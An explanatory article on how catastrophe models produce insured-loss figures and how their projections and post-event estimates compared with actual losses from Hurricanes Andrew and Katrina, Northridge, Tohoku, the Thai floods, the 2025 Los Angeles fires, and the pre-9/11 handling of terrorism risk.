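# How terrorism, pandemic and cyber catastrophe models have compared with actual losses

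## How does a catastrophe model produce a loss figure, and what would count as testing it?

A catastrophe model is a computer program that simulates many possible disasters, gives each one a yearly rate and a loss, and uses these to estimate how much an insurer could lose on a set of policies. Insurers use the results to set premiums, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to judge whether they could survive a very bad year.

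Catastrophe modelling developed around hurricanes and earthquakes. One of its founding texts, Clark's *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986), explained that an insurer could not simply average its past claims, because big disasters are rare and the property in their path changes between them. The San Francisco earthquake of 1906 caused losses of $364 million, about $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, yet some estimates for a repeat exceeded $30 billion. Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in 1994 led the rest of the industry to adopt the method, according to NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a draft guide from the association of US state insurance regulators. The modelling firm RMS released a terrorism model in 2002. Its competitor Verisk now models terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks as well as storms, according to the company's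 *Modeling Extreme Event Risk*.

### From event to insured loss

Every model starts with an event set, the list of disasters it can simulate, each with a yearly rate. Clark built hers from US storm records for 1900 to 1985, in which 113 hurricanes made landfall. For each simulated year, the program drew a number of landfalls from a distribution fitted to those records. It then drew each storm's landfall point between Texas and Maine, central pressure, radius of strongest winds, forward speed and direction, so the event set included storms that had never happened. Clark smoothed the landfall counts across neighbouring stretches of coast, because a stretch with no recorded hurricane might still be hit. Meteorologists set upper and lower limits on the storm properties, "somewhat subjectively" in her words, and the program redrew any value outside them to exclude storms the experts thought impossible.

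Later event sets are much larger but are based on nearly as little historical data. *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026) says the traditional method varies a few hundred recorded events to produce tens of thousands of simulated ones. Good records of European windstorms go back only about 50 years. In Bermuda:Re+ILS's *The evolving face of cat models*, modellers at Impact Forecasting described how their field moved from resampling old storms to running weather and climate models, which generate physically plausible storms that nobody has recorded.

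The model next calculates the intensity of each event at each insured place. Clark's program computed a maximum wind speed for every zip code in the affected area, which fell with distance from the band of strongest winds and with hours since landfall. An earthquake model calculates ground shaking, and a terrorism model calculates blast pressure or the spread of a toxic chemical. A cyber model has no map to work on, so it uses information about which firms depend on the thing that failed, such as a cloud provider that many of them share.

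Damage functions then convert intensity into the share of a property's value lost. Engineers derive these functions from laboratory tests, surveys of damaged buildings and insurers' claims data, and use a different function for a wooden house than for a steel-framed office. The calculation also needs the insurer's record of what it covers, where, and for how much. *NatPar* (2026) treats this exposure data as a separate component, and often the one that changes fastest. If the insurer does not know a building's age or construction, the program fills in a default, which makes the result less certain.

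The model applies policy terms last. Suppose a storm does $2 million of damage to a warehouse whose policy has a $500,000 deductible and a $1 million limit. The owner bears the first $500,000, the insurer pays the next $1 million, and the owner bears the remaining $500,000. The event's insured loss is the sum of insurers' payments across all policies.

### Rates, losses and return periods

At this point the model has become a table of events, each with a yearly rate and a mean loss. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, set out the arithmetic that follows. The average annual loss is the expected loss per year:

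Average annual loss = sum over all events of (yearly rate × loss)

The exceedance probability of an amount is the chance that losses in a year reach or pass it. Modellers usually assume that events arrive independently at constant rates (a Poisson process). For a single event of that size or more, the formula is then:

Exceedance probability = 1 − e^(−R), where R is the summed yearly rate of all events that cost the amount or more

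Return period = 1 / exceedance probability

A model with only three events shows how these behave.

| Loss | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Rate of a loss this large or larger | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.02 | $20 million | 0.0245 | about 41 years |
| $10 billion | 0.004 | $40 million | 0.0045 | about 222 years |
| $50 billion | 0.0005 | $25 million | 0.0005 | about 2,000 years |

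The average annual loss is $85 million. A loss of $10 billion or more is expected about once every 222 years, which is 1 divided by 0.0045. The exact formula includes an exponential, which adds only half a year.

The average annual loss in this model is $85 million, but nearly 98% of years have no loss and the rest cost at least $1 billion. An insurer would have a 78.3% chance of going ten years without a loss. Removing the $50 billion event lowers the average annual loss to $60 million and lengthens the return period of a $10 billion loss to 250 years, but it raises the chance of a decade without a loss only to 78.7%. Ten years of claims could therefore hardly distinguish the two models, even though one implies a premium almost a third lower. The same problem affects any test of a rare-event model against a short history.

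Commercial models have too many events for a table like this, so their users rank simulated years by loss. Verisk explains that the 40th largest loss in a 10,000-year catalogue has an exceedance probability of 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%, which makes it the 250-year loss. Clark simulated 2,000 years for a hypothetical insurer with $7.2 billion of liabilities. The insurer's expected loss was $9 million a year and its 100-year loss was $118 million.

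A 250-year loss can occur two years running or not for centuries, as US regulators explain in the final version of their modelling primer, adopted in August 2025 and attached to the minutes in NAIC's *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary* (2025). Return periods can be calculated on two bases, which people often confuse. The occurrence basis uses the largest single event loss in a year, and the aggregate basis uses the year's total. In Homer and Li's illustration, a year with losses of 500 and 300 counts as 500 on the occurrence basis and 800 on the aggregate basis.

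### What a real event can test

Clark acknowledged that she could not check her model's estimate of the long-run average loss for a particular spread of property: "There are no actual data to compare to the model output." She could check the model's assumptions, including whether simulated storms resembled recorded ones and whether the engineering calculations gave roughly the right amount of damage for a given wind. For perils other than hurricanes, it helps to assess more parts of the model separately, because it can do well on one and badly on another. A real event can provide evidence about the stated frequency, the event set, the size of the loss given the event, and how the policies respond.

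Testing a model's event frequencies requires many events. German windstorm is about as favourable a case as exists. *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) draws on 100 storms from the 22 years to 2020 and compares the yearly counts with simulated ones. Even this record has fewer storms at the costly end, and in ten of those years no storm cost insurers more than €200 million. Users with less data can instead ask what return period the model implies for each historical event, as Actuaries Institute's *The Use of Catastrophe Model Results by Actuaries* (2024), guidance for the Australian profession, suggests. If several losses from the past 30 years all come out as 500-year events, the model's rates are probably too low. A single such loss is weak evidence, because a rare event can fall within a short record by chance.

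The event-set test is different because one event can decide it. If nothing in the set resembles what happened, the model in effect gave that event a probability of zero, and adjusting the rates of the other events won't fix that. Deciding whether an event resembles one in the set takes some judgement. A hurricane that lands ten miles from the nearest simulated track is in the set for practical purposes, but a loss caused by a mechanism nobody simulated is not. A model may also include an event but omit part of the loss it causes. The Actuaries Institute lists storm surge, fire following an earthquake and the jump in repair costs after a big disaster among the things a model may leave out or treat inadequately.

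Agreement between vendors' models is weak evidence that they are accurate, because models that all omit the same event can agree and still be wrong. Users often blend models, and Homer and Li mention that Florida's state hurricane fund took a weighted average of five. But the spread between models measures only how far they differ from one another. *Physics-Based Seismic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (2026) states formally, for earthquakes, that this spread severely understates the error when the distance between reality and the models' average is much greater than the spread.

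A modeller can test the size of the loss by entering a real event's physical characteristics and the property in its path into the model, then comparing the result with the claims. Clark noted that the data for this were often missing, and she doubted that modellers should recalibrate to a handful of events, because chance plays such a large part in a single disaster. Event tables allow for this chance. One row in Homer and Li's illustration has a mean loss of 500 and a standard deviation of 1,000, so a real loss three times the mean would be unremarkable. A close match can also mislead if the model understates wind speeds and overstates the fragility of buildings, because the two errors can offset each other.

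Policy response is the part that natural science cannot help with. A model may get the event and the physical damage right and still miss the insured loss, because a court reads an exclusion narrowly or because policyholders claim under silent cover (policies that neither name the peril nor exclude it).

### Projections, estimates and the loss that counts

Much of what the press reports as a model's prediction is a post-event estimate, made in the days or weeks after a disaster, before insurers have settled most claims. A projection, by contrast, is made in advance. It assigns probabilities to losses that may never occur, and in principle all four tests apply to it. A post-event estimate no longer involves the event's probability, because the event has already happened. *QuPARA* (2013) describes one way to produce such an estimate when the real disaster is not in the catalogue. The vendor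 selects similar simulated events, weights them by how well they match, and combines their loss distributions. An accurate estimate supports the damage functions and the policy assumptions, but it is not evidence that the model had given the event a sensible rate beforehand.

After Hurricane Andrew made landfall, modellers estimated that insurers could lose as much as $13 billion. Companies that relied on their own claims history did not believe the figure. Estimates of the final cost differ, with the NAIC putting it at $15.5 billion and Verisk at more than $16 billion, so the modellers' figure was at least 16% too low.

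A comparison must also use one kind of loss throughout. Economic loss is all of the damage, and insured loss is the part that insurers pay. Weather and climate disasters in 2023 caused $380 billion of economic loss worldwide, of which insurance covered 31%, or roughly $118 billion, according to figures from the broker Aon reported by NAIC. *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, from the model vendor RMS, compares terrorism with hurricanes and earthquakes using losses before any policy terms are applied, and doesn't allow for how many businesses buy terrorism cover. Those figures would be higher than insurers' actual payments even if every rate in the model were correct.

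### Perils without long records or physical laws

Hurricane modellers can use physics to fill some of the gaps in the historical record. For example, they can calculate how quickly a storm stronger than any on record would weaken as it moved inland. Terrorism modellers have no such equations, and NAIC acknowledges in its primer that, with so little history, experts must rely on judgement about how often attacks will happen, where, and how severe they will be.

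RMS offered two substitutes, the theory of asymmetric warfare and what it called the laws of social networks. The first holds that attackers choose the weapons and targets that promise the most damage for the least effort. The second holds that each person who joins a plot makes a leak more likely, so large plots tend to fail. The model's event set contained more than 90,000 simulated attacks on 9,800 targets, using 35 methods. To estimate how often attacks occur, RMS counted plots that had ended in terrorism convictions and the few that police had failed to stop.

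Attackers can switch target or method when one becomes harder, and the police adapt in turn, so last decade's attack rate reflects conditions that have since changed. RMS likened attackers who take the path of least resistance to hurricanes moving towards low pressure, but thel​ikeness fails on this crucial point because a hurricane does not change course when a city strengthens its roofs. RMS drew the opposite lesson from adaptation, arguing that governments clamp down after any successful attack, which makes a run of further attacks unlikely and yearly losses less volatile than those from natural hazards. That is an empirical claim about how people and governments behave, and checking it takes years of outcomes.

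The firm also put the model's coefficient of variation at almost six times the average annual loss, presumably meaning that the standard deviation of yearly losses was about six times their mean. It offered this as a measure of uncertainty, but the ratio measures only how much losses would vary from year to year if the model's rates were right. The ratio is about 15 for the three-event model above, even though that model's rates are treated as known exactly.

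Critics have objected that there have been too few successful large attacks to draw accurate conclusions from, and that nobody can model human behaviour. Chris Folkman of RMS replied in Bermuda:Re+ILS that an attack large enough to trouble insurers takes millions of dollars, years of planning and dozens of operatives, and so does not depend on anyone's whim. That is hard to reconcile with RMS's own view that plots with many operatives are the most likely to fail. He argues more convincingly that even someone who rejects the model's probabilities can use it to learn that one building has twice the potential loss of another. That comparison helps an underwriter choose between buildings, but it cannot set the price of insuring either one.

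Part of the difficulty with new perils is that they have little history. Epidemiology has equations for how a disease spreads, but none for what governments will order closed. Cyber risk is only as old as the networks it threatens, which change faster than coastlines do, and an attack on them can reach firms on every continent at once. The NAIC finds that vendors differ considerably in how they define scenarios, generate events, measure a firm's vulnerability and estimate the cost of the damage. Those choices affect every stage of the calculation, from the event set to the dollar loss.

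## How well have hurricane and earthquake models done?

Terrorism, pandemic and cyber modellers have much less data than hurricane and earthquake modellers, so their models are unlikely to be more accurate. Applied Insurance Research (AIR), RMS and EQECAT produced most of the figures in this comparison. Karen Clark founded AIR in 1987, and Verisk now owns it.

### Hurricane Andrew and Northridge

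At the start of the 1992 season, insurers thought the worst hurricane that could hit the US coast would cost the whole industry $7 billion, Clark recalled in PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016). *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) quotes the rating agency A. M. Best as saying that many weather experts put the worst case below $10 billion. The costliest hurricane so far had been Hugo in 1989, at about $4 billion, but its strongest winds had crossed a thinly populated part of South Carolina. Coastal property had meanwhile multiplied, but insurers weren't tracking how much of it they covered, and they estimated their possible catastrophe losses from premium income.

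Before Hurricane Andrew, AIR's model had estimated that a major hurricane striking Miami would cause more than $30 billion in losses, which few people believed. After Andrew came ashore south of the city on August 24, 1992, AIR issued an early estimate of $13 billion. AIR's founder, Karen Clark, said in Insurance Journal's *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022) that one client bet her £5 that losses wouldn't pass $6 billion. Property Claim Services (PCS), which compiles the US insurance industry's losses, put the final figure at $15.5 billion.

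Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, say the firm estimated that losses could reach "as high as" $13 billion, but Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026) says the estimate was that losses could exceed that amount. The actual loss contradicts AIR's estimate only if $13 billion was meant as a maximum. Either way, AIR was much closer than its clients. Part of the shortfall probably came from the damage functions and repair costs. Investigators found that building code violations, faulty designs and shortages of materials and tradesmen had increased the losses, and insurers then adjusted their damage functions.

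Andrew tested estimates of loss size rather than frequency, but Clark also addressed frequency in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, published in November 1992, where she argued that the storm was not a freak event. Its winds nearly matched Hugo's, but it struck Dade County, which alone had more than half as many people as South Carolina. Her model's Miami figure may have been too low. She has since said that Andrew would have cost close to $60 billion if it had landed about 50 miles further north, although the model's figure was for any major hurricane, including ones weaker than Andrew.

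Lecomte and Gahagan count nine insurers that became insolvent as a direct result of Andrew, and a tenth that failed when Florida's guaranty fund charged the surviving companies for claims the first nine could not pay. AIR counts 11 in *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*. Most were small, and eight of the first nine had surpluses (assets beyond what they owed) between $1.4 million and $4.4 million. By early 1993, 39 insurers planned to cancel or not renew 844,433 Florida policies. Lecomte and Gahagan list new information from catastrophe models among the reasons. The industry had adopted the models largely because of one good estimate for one storm, and Lecomte and Gahagan still called them "unproven" in 1998.

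The Northridge earthquake, which struck Los Angeles in January 1994, shows that early loss estimates of any kind can be far too low. The first estimates were about $2.5 billion. Estimates then rose month after month for more than two years, because nobody knows the full extent of earthquake damage until builders open up the walls. A later survey of insurers put the loss at $12.5 billion, and a Californian insurers' association gave a final tally of over $15.3 billion in Insurance Journal's *10th Anniversary of Northridge Earthquake Remembered* (2004). Both figures are at least five times the first estimates.

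### Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005. All three vendors immediately published estimated loss ranges and then raised them. PropertyCasualty360's *Guy Carpenter Summarizes Hurricane Katrina* (2005) lists the initial ranges together.

| Insured loss, $ billion | AIR | EQECAT | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At landfall | 12–26 | 9–16 | 10–25 |
| Following days | 18–25 | 14–22 | 20–35, without the New Orleans flood |
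| Later in September | 26.1 | – | 40–60, with the flood |

PCS's first figure, in October, was $34.4 billion. Insurance Journal's *Katrina 5 Years Later* (2010) reported that, after five years, private insurers had paid $41.1 billion and the federal flood programme another $16.1 billion. The private total was 58% above the top of AIR's first range and more than two and a half times the top of EQECAT's. Only the last RMS range included it, near the bottom. The comparison is a little rough, because PCS's count leaves out oil platforms and shipping. Insurance Insider's *Eqecat adds flood damage to Katrina estimates* reported that EQECAT later put offshore energy and commercial flood losses at a combined $11 billion to $19 billion.

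The models' most conspicuous miss was the flooding of New Orleans during Katrina. They overrated the city's levees and, Clark said in Insurance Journal's *The Ghost of Hurricane Katrina Haunts Catastrophe Modelers* (2025), assumed a much less damaging storm surge for a Category 3 hurricane. The category measures wind speed, but the height of the surge also depends on the storm's size and the water it has already set moving, as Ellingson (2007) explained in *Storm Surge, Katrina and Super Cats*, a presentation for RMS. Katrina had been a Category 5 over the Gulf and was still pushing that water when its winds dropped. New Orleans had also flooded in 1965, when Hurricane Betsy brought a 12-foot surge and left 60,000 people homeless. Modelers therefore had good reason to include a flooded New Orleans in their event sets, but their programs did not simulate levee failures.

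Insurers neglected flood because their standard policies exclude it. Jayanta Guin, AIR's vice-president, said in Insurance Journal's *How Did Catastrophe Models Weather Katrina?* (2005) that AIR's model covered surge but held no data on inland flooding for that reason. But private insurers sold flood cover above the federal programme's limits, mostly to businesses and owners of expensive homes. Adjusters also had to decide, house by house, whether wind or water had done the damage. In Claims Journal's *RMS* (2005), RMS attributed $15 billion to $25 billion of its $40 billion to $60 billion loss estimate to the New Orleans flood.

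Flood can't explain the whole gap, however. AIR Worldwide (2005) published its last estimate a month after landfall, following engineers' surveys on the ground. The estimate included wind, surge and flood, but at $26.1 billion it was still more than a third too low. The rest of the gap must have come from the property data, the cost of repairs or the way policies paid out.

The property data were bad. Clark said that insurers had miscoded the locations of commercial buildings and understated their values. Andrew Castaldi of the reinsurer Swiss Re said that local insurers using the models in 2004 had often been off by a factor of two or three, typically because of poor data or losses the models left out. Clark has not put all the blame on the data. In Carrier Management (2015) she acknowledged that the surge models were inadequate. She also blamed insurers' reliance on the probable maximum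 loss, a single modelled figure at a chosen return period. An insurer whose figure depended mostly on one stretch of coast could insure much more property on another without the figure changing.

### Demand surge

The same damage to a building costs more to repair after a large disaster than after a small one, because thousands of owners want the same roofers and plywood. Insurers call this demand surge. Olsen and Porter (2011), in *What We Know about Demand Surge*, put the extra cost at 20% or more but found no standard definition of demand surge and no generally accepted theory that predicts it.

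Commercial models usually multiply the damage by a factor, typically between 1.0 and 1.6, before they apply deductibles and limits. The order matters because the deductible stays the same when repair costs rise. If a house has $100,000 of damage and a $20,000 deductible, the insurer pays $80,000. A factor of 1.35 raises the damage to $135,000 and the insurer's payment to $115,000, so a 35% rise in repair costs increases the claim by 44%.

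Reconstruction costs rose by an estimated 30% to 40% after Hurricane Katrina, according to the reinsurer Munich Re, cited in the paper *Insured Loss Inflation*. After Superstorm Sandy in 2012, the early figure was only 2%, according to a Verisk subsidiary quoted in Claims Journal (2013). Modellers therefore have to guess, before the event, how a regional building trade will cope.

Ellingson listed three further ways losses grow after a very large disaster. Damage worsens while repairs wait, as it did in New Orleans when rain entered broken roofs and evacuated owners could not return for weeks. Overstretched insurers check claims less strictly. Politicians press insurers to pay for losses that policies do not cover. He also pointed out that fire did much more damage than shaking in the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. A modeller can learn almost nothing about any of these effects from engineers'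 tests of walls and roofs.

### The five-year forecasts of 2006

The 2004 and 2005 seasons cost insurers over $80 billion, and in 2006 all three vendors issued new hurricane rates. Their standard rates were based on landfalls since 1900. The new rates covered only the next five years, on the theory that the Atlantic had been unusually warm since 1995 and that warm water feeds hurricanes. AIR forecast sea temperatures and related them statistically to hurricane risk by region. RMS used statistical analysis and asked a panel of experts for a consensus on 2006 to 2010. AIR and RMS each raised expected national losses by 40%, and EQECAT raised them by 35% to 37%.

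The vendors differed in how strongly they recommended these forecasts. AIR, still led by Clark, told clients that its standard model remained the most credible. In 2007 it replaced the forecast with a catalogue of warm-ocean years that raised modelled losses by 16%. RMS recommended its forecast for all standard uses, including by regulators. It also submitted the forecast to the Florida commission that vets hurricane models, but later withdrew it. Consumer groups attacked the higher rates. RMS responded in Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007) that researchers widely expected the busy period to last at least another ten years.

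Clark left to start her own firm, Karen Clark & Company, and began scoring the forecasts. She described her method in an article for the Society of Actuaries (2009). She took $10 billion as the long-term average yearly loss, raised it by each vendor's stated percentage, added up the years and compared the total with PCS's figures. Because the vendors had not published storm counts, she scaled up the long-term counts by the same percentages. Artemis' *Near term hurricane models overestimate losses, says Karen Clark & Co* gives her totals for the full five years.

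| | Long-term average | AIR | EQECAT | RMS | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricanes, 2006–2008 | 17.7 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 25.2 | 19 |
| US landfalls, 2006–2008 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 4 |
| Insured loss, 2006–2008 ($ billion) | 30 | 37.2 | 40.8 | 42 | 13.3 |
| Insured loss, 2006–2010 ($ billion) | 50 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 | 15.2 |

Actual losses were about a quarter of what the vendors had projected and less than a third of the long-term average. In the first three years the Atlantic produced slightly more hurricanes than usual, but fewer than usual reached the United States. The theory was about the number of storms in the ocean, not the number that hit cities and cause insured losses. *A Retrospective on 10 Years of Modeling Hurricane Risk*, a later AIR paper, explains that sea temperature accounts for less than 1% of the variation in US landfalls, while steering winds, which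 nobody can forecast more than a few days ahead, account for about 80% of the variation in storm tracks.

The vendors replied in PropertyCasualty360 (2011). RMS said that Clark had confused an average over many five-year periods with a prediction for one of them. David Smith of EQECAT objected to starting the count in 2006. Clark had put the models' figure at $12 billion to $13 billion a year. Actual losses averaged about $3 billion a year from 2006 to 2010, but about $15 billion a year if the count began in 2004.

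RMS's objection is persuasive for dollar losses. One more Katrina in 2010 would have brought the five-year total to about $56 billion, close to AIR's projection, and reversed the verdict. Smith's objection is weaker because the 2004 and 2005 seasons had prompted the vendors to raise their rates, so counting those seasons tests the forecast partly on the data that prompted it.

Landfall counts are steadier than dollars, and they allow a rough calculation. Four hurricanes made landfall in the five years. If landfalls follow a Poisson process with an expected number m, then:

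Chance of four or fewer = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + m³/6 + m⁴/24)

At the long-term rate of 1.7 a year, m is 8.5 and the chance is about 7%. At the 2.3 a year that Clark derived for EQECAT, m is 11.5 and the chance is about 1%. A count of exactly four is six times as likely under the long-term rate. This is good evidence against the higher rate, but it is not decisive, because real storms cluster more than a Poisson process allows, and Clark's derived counts are too high if a vendor expected part of the extra loss to come from stronger storms. Clark's firm concluded that the models had "not demonstrated any skill" at near-term projection, which Pielke (2011) quotes with approval in *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions*. That wording is about right, because it does not imply that the rates were wrong.

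AIR went further in its 2015 retrospective, calling the rush to higher rates an overreaction of the kind catastrophe models were supposed to prevent. From 2006 to 2014, hurricanes made landfall at about half the long-term rate, and losses were about a third of the average in AIR's standard model. Clark and AIR both competed with RMS, so neither was a neutral judge.

RMS kept its five-year rates. It told InsuranceERM (*RMS responds to AIR's attack on hurricane risk modelling*) that it had abandoned the expert panel, and that its method had beaten the long-term average in trial forecasts for every five-year period of the past 50 years. By 2021, the forecast combined 13 statistical models, which RMS weighted by how well each reproduced past landfalls (Waters, 2021, *North Atlantic Hurricane Version 21*). This is more disciplined than polling experts, but the modellers chose and weighted the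 13 models knowing how the half-century had turned out, so success over that period is weaker evidence than success in forecasts made in advance. At some point RMS also went back to long-term rates as its base case for catastrophe bonds (Insurance Insider ILS, *RMS resets to long-term base case for hurricane bonds*).

### Japan and Thailand in 2011

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake broke the Japan Trench off Tohoku, in the north-east of the country. The agencies behind Japan's national hazard maps had expected nothing above 8.4 there, according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Aftershocks and the Lessons Learned*, and EQECAT's models stopped at 8.75. Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and the step from 8.4 to 9.0 means about eight times the energy. (EQECAT itself described the earthquake as at least eight times stronger than any it had modelled in that area, in Claims Journal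 (2011), which fits the lower cap better than the higher one.)

Scientists had based the cap on the region's recorded earthquakes, which included many strong ones but none of magnitude 9. They also expected the fault to break in pieces. Six earthquake sources ruptured together, while the official estimate had allowed for two, according to a presentation to the Casualty Actuarial Society (2011). The event set clearly failed, in the country where insurers might least have expected it to.

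The loss estimates were nevertheless close to the insured loss. Two days after the earthquake, AIR estimated $15 billion to $35 billion. It narrowed this to $20 billion to $30 billion later in March, once satellite images showed how far the tsunami had reached. AIR later put the insured loss at about $30.7 billion (PropertyCasualty360, *With Info From Tohoku, AIR Builds Japan Earthquake*, 2013). AIR made both estimates after the earthquake, so it no longer mattered that the event sets had not included one of that magnitude.

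AIR scientists Shen-Tu and Mahdyiar (2011), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, also found the size of the loss less surprising than the earthquake's magnitude. This may be because a smaller earthquake nearer Tokyo could presumably have cost insurers as much, so a model with no magnitude 9 earthquake could still include a year with $30 billion in insured losses. In its first estimate, AIR Worldwide (2011) found that losses became extremely large if the simulated rupture extended south towards Tokyo, where far more insured property stands. The models did not simulate the tsunami or the damage to nuclear plants at all. Robert Muir-Wood of RMS conceded in PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Modelers Reassess Quake, Tsunami Risks After Japan Event* (2011) that earthquake models would have to include tsunamis from then on.

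Later that year, floods in Thailand cost insurers between $15 billion and $20 billion, according to figures from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. Insurance Post's *Guy Carpenter probes causes of Thailand flood losses* reports the figures. That is about as much as Andrew cost, before adjusting for inflation. Insurers had no model of Thai flooding in use, so there is no projection to compare with the loss. They had classed Thailand as a country without catastrophe risk, according to Asia Insurance Review, although the Chao Phraya basin floods every year. Manufacturers had crowded into industrial parks on the flood plain, and the insurers of those factories and of their customers' supply chains had not added up their potential losses.

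A commentator quoted in Insurance Journal (2012) said that the Thai floods were no "Black Swan", though they are sometimes described as unforeseeable, and that the industry had never given the risk enough attention. *Are you prepared for the next Thailand flood?*, by the modelling firm JBA, reports industry estimates of a return period between 60 and 200 years, which imply a roughly 5% to 15% chance of such a flood in any decade. JBA and others released Thai flood models soon after the floods.

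### What vendors repaired, and what keeps going wrong

Vendors have been good at adding whatever the last disaster showed was missing. Their hurricane models now include storm surge, AIR rebuilt its Japanese earthquake model using ground motions and claims from the Tohoku earthquake, and Thailand now has flood models. But these fixes tend to be specific to the problem that prompted them. In 2024 Hurricane Helene caused floods and landslides in the mountains around Asheville, North Carolina, and the broker Jencap concluded that traditional models had concentrated on the coast and underestimated inland flooding. Water damage had also been the models' weak point when Katrina hit the coast 19 years earlier. Much of the damage around Asheville was uninsured because many homeowners there had no flood insurance.

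Bad property data have been a problem for just as long. In 2025 Clark still called the quality of commercial data astonishingly poor, and she pointed out that nobody hurries to fix it because higher property values in the data mean higher modelled losses and probably higher premiums.

Vendors' estimates of insured losses from the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 differed enough that the ranges from RMS (by then part of Moody's) and CoreLogic did not overlap. RMS estimated $20 billion to $30 billion, Verisk $28 billion to $35 billion, and CoreLogic $35 billion to $45 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Verisk Estimates Insured Losses for Palisades and Eaton Fires* (2025).

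Differences in scope explain only some of this. Carrier Management (2025) noted that Verisk counted two fires and no smoke damage, whereas RMS also counted smoke damage and the smaller fires. RMS should therefore have had the higher estimate, but its range was lower. Karen Clark's firm estimated $28 billion. It told Artemis that a main uncertainty was how many owners in the burned areas had insurance, which a better fire model could not have resolved.

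## Why had insurers charged almost nothing for terrorism before September 11?

By 2001, modellers had been working on hurricanes for more than a decade, but US insurers had no comparable model of terrorism. Commercial policies typically covered terrorism losses like any others, at no additional cost to the policyholder, according to Webel's (2025) testimony to Congress, *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*.

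This free cover resulted from how insurers write property policies. A policy insures against perils such as fire, explosion or the impact of an aircraft, whatever the cause. If an office burned down, the insurer owed the same amount whether faulty wiring or a bomb had started the fire, unless the policy excluded terrorism. Munich Re's *11. September 2001*, a German-language study published within weeks of the attacks, explains this rule. Such exclusions were "virtually nonexistent" in US commercial policies, according to Hartwig and Wilkinson's *Terrorism Risk* (2011). Cover that a policy provides without mentioning the risk is called silent cover, and Hemenway's *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026) reports that some policies covered terrorism this way while others mentioned it.

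Munich Re says that insurers decided whether to cover political violence based on a country's long-term political climate and whether its police could keep order. Britain, Spain and South Africa had special pools for the risk, while the United States presumably looked safe by those criteria. Munich Re concedes that this approach helped keep terrorism from getting the attention it needed.

### The bombs of the 1990s

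Insurers had warnings. The table shows the bombings in Britain and the United States in the 1990s that cost insurers more than $150 million, with September 11 for comparison. The IRA carried out the ones in Britain. The data come from the reinsurer Swiss Re's list of the costliest terrorist attacks, which Hartwig and Wilkinson reproduce.

| Attack | Insured property loss (2010 $ million) | Deaths |
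|---|---|---|
| London financial district, April 1992 | 826 | 3 |
| World Trade Center garage, February 1993 | 770 | 6 |
| Near the NatWest Tower, London, April 1993 | 1,117 | 1 |
| Oklahoma City, April 1995 | 179 | 166 |
| London Docklands, February 1996 | 319 | 2 |
| Manchester, June 1996 | 917 | 0 |
| September 11, 2001 | 23,140 | 2,982 |

The two American bombings together cost $949 million, or about $95 million a year over the ten years to 2000. If insurers had charged that amount each year for terrorism, they would have needed about 244 years of premiums to pay for the property losses of September 11. The earlier attacks were also all bombings that left the largest buildings standing, so insurers could not use past claims to estimate how much damage a collapsing skyscraper would do to neighbouring buildings.

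European insurers reacted to the IRA's bombs by excluding terrorism. In Lynch's *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, Robert Hartwig, then chief economist of the Insurance Information Institute, a US industry body, recalled that exclusions had become commonplace in Europe. A few also appeared in the United States after 1993. American insurers knew about the IRA's bombs, but most had not paid for enough of the damage to change their policies.

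Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owns the reinsurer General Re, wrote in *Warren Buffett’s 2001 Shareholder Letter* that the whole industry had gone wrong by "focusing on experience, rather than exposure", meaning that insurers had looked at past claims rather than at what they could have to pay. General Re had priced property cover by adding up the expected costs of windstorm, fire, explosion and earthquake, and had taken on a huge terrorism risk for no premium. Buffett faulted himself for recognizing the danger before the attacks but not acting on it.

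Buffett blamed General Re for its prices and for failing to limit how much it could lose in one event. Charging too little was probably the smaller mistake. The attacks eventually cost insurers about $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars. If insurers had expected an attack of that size once a century, the average annual loss would have been $325 million, spread over all the commercial policies in the country. A modest surcharge could have covered that, but it would not have stopped any one company from insuring too much in lower Manhattan.

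### The maximum loss for the twin towers

Underwriters decide how much of a building to insure by estimating its probable maximum loss. Munich Re defines this as the highest loss from one event that a cautious underwriter should consider probable, based on rare losses that have already happened. For a single skyscraper, underwriters made the estimate using their judgement rather than a model.

Underwriters estimated how much they could lose on a high-rise by considering a fire. If the building had adequate barriers between its parts, they assumed that the fire would destroy only some of the insured value, then added costs such as clearing debris. Some insurers also considered an air crash or arson in several places at once, but only in unusual cases, such as a building under an airport's approach path. Insurers did not think that towers the size of the World Trade Center's could be totally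 destroyed.

Munich Re's 1999 brochure on high-rise buildings used the 1993 bomb to illustrate how much income businesses lose when they cannot use their offices. The company also considered a separate maximum loss for terrorism, but decided it was unnecessary because it did not regard such an attack as probable. This was consistent with the definition, but it left improbable events out of the calculation, however large the losses would be. A catastrophe model would have included such an attack and given it a low yearly rate.

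The developer Larry Silverstein leased the towers in the summer of 2001 and arranged $3.55 billion of cover from 22 insurers. Swiss Re, one of the 22, later said while fighting him in court that he had valued the property at $5 billion, including business interruption, but had refused to pay for that much cover (Insurance Journal, 2002). Soon after the attacks, a spokesperson for the Insurance Information Institute told the journalist Collinson that the loss of both towers had seemed too remote and that the buyer had insured against a "probable rather than a possible maximum loss". The spokesperson also put the cover at only $1.5 billion, so they may have been describing normal practice rather than speaking from inside knowledge of the deal.

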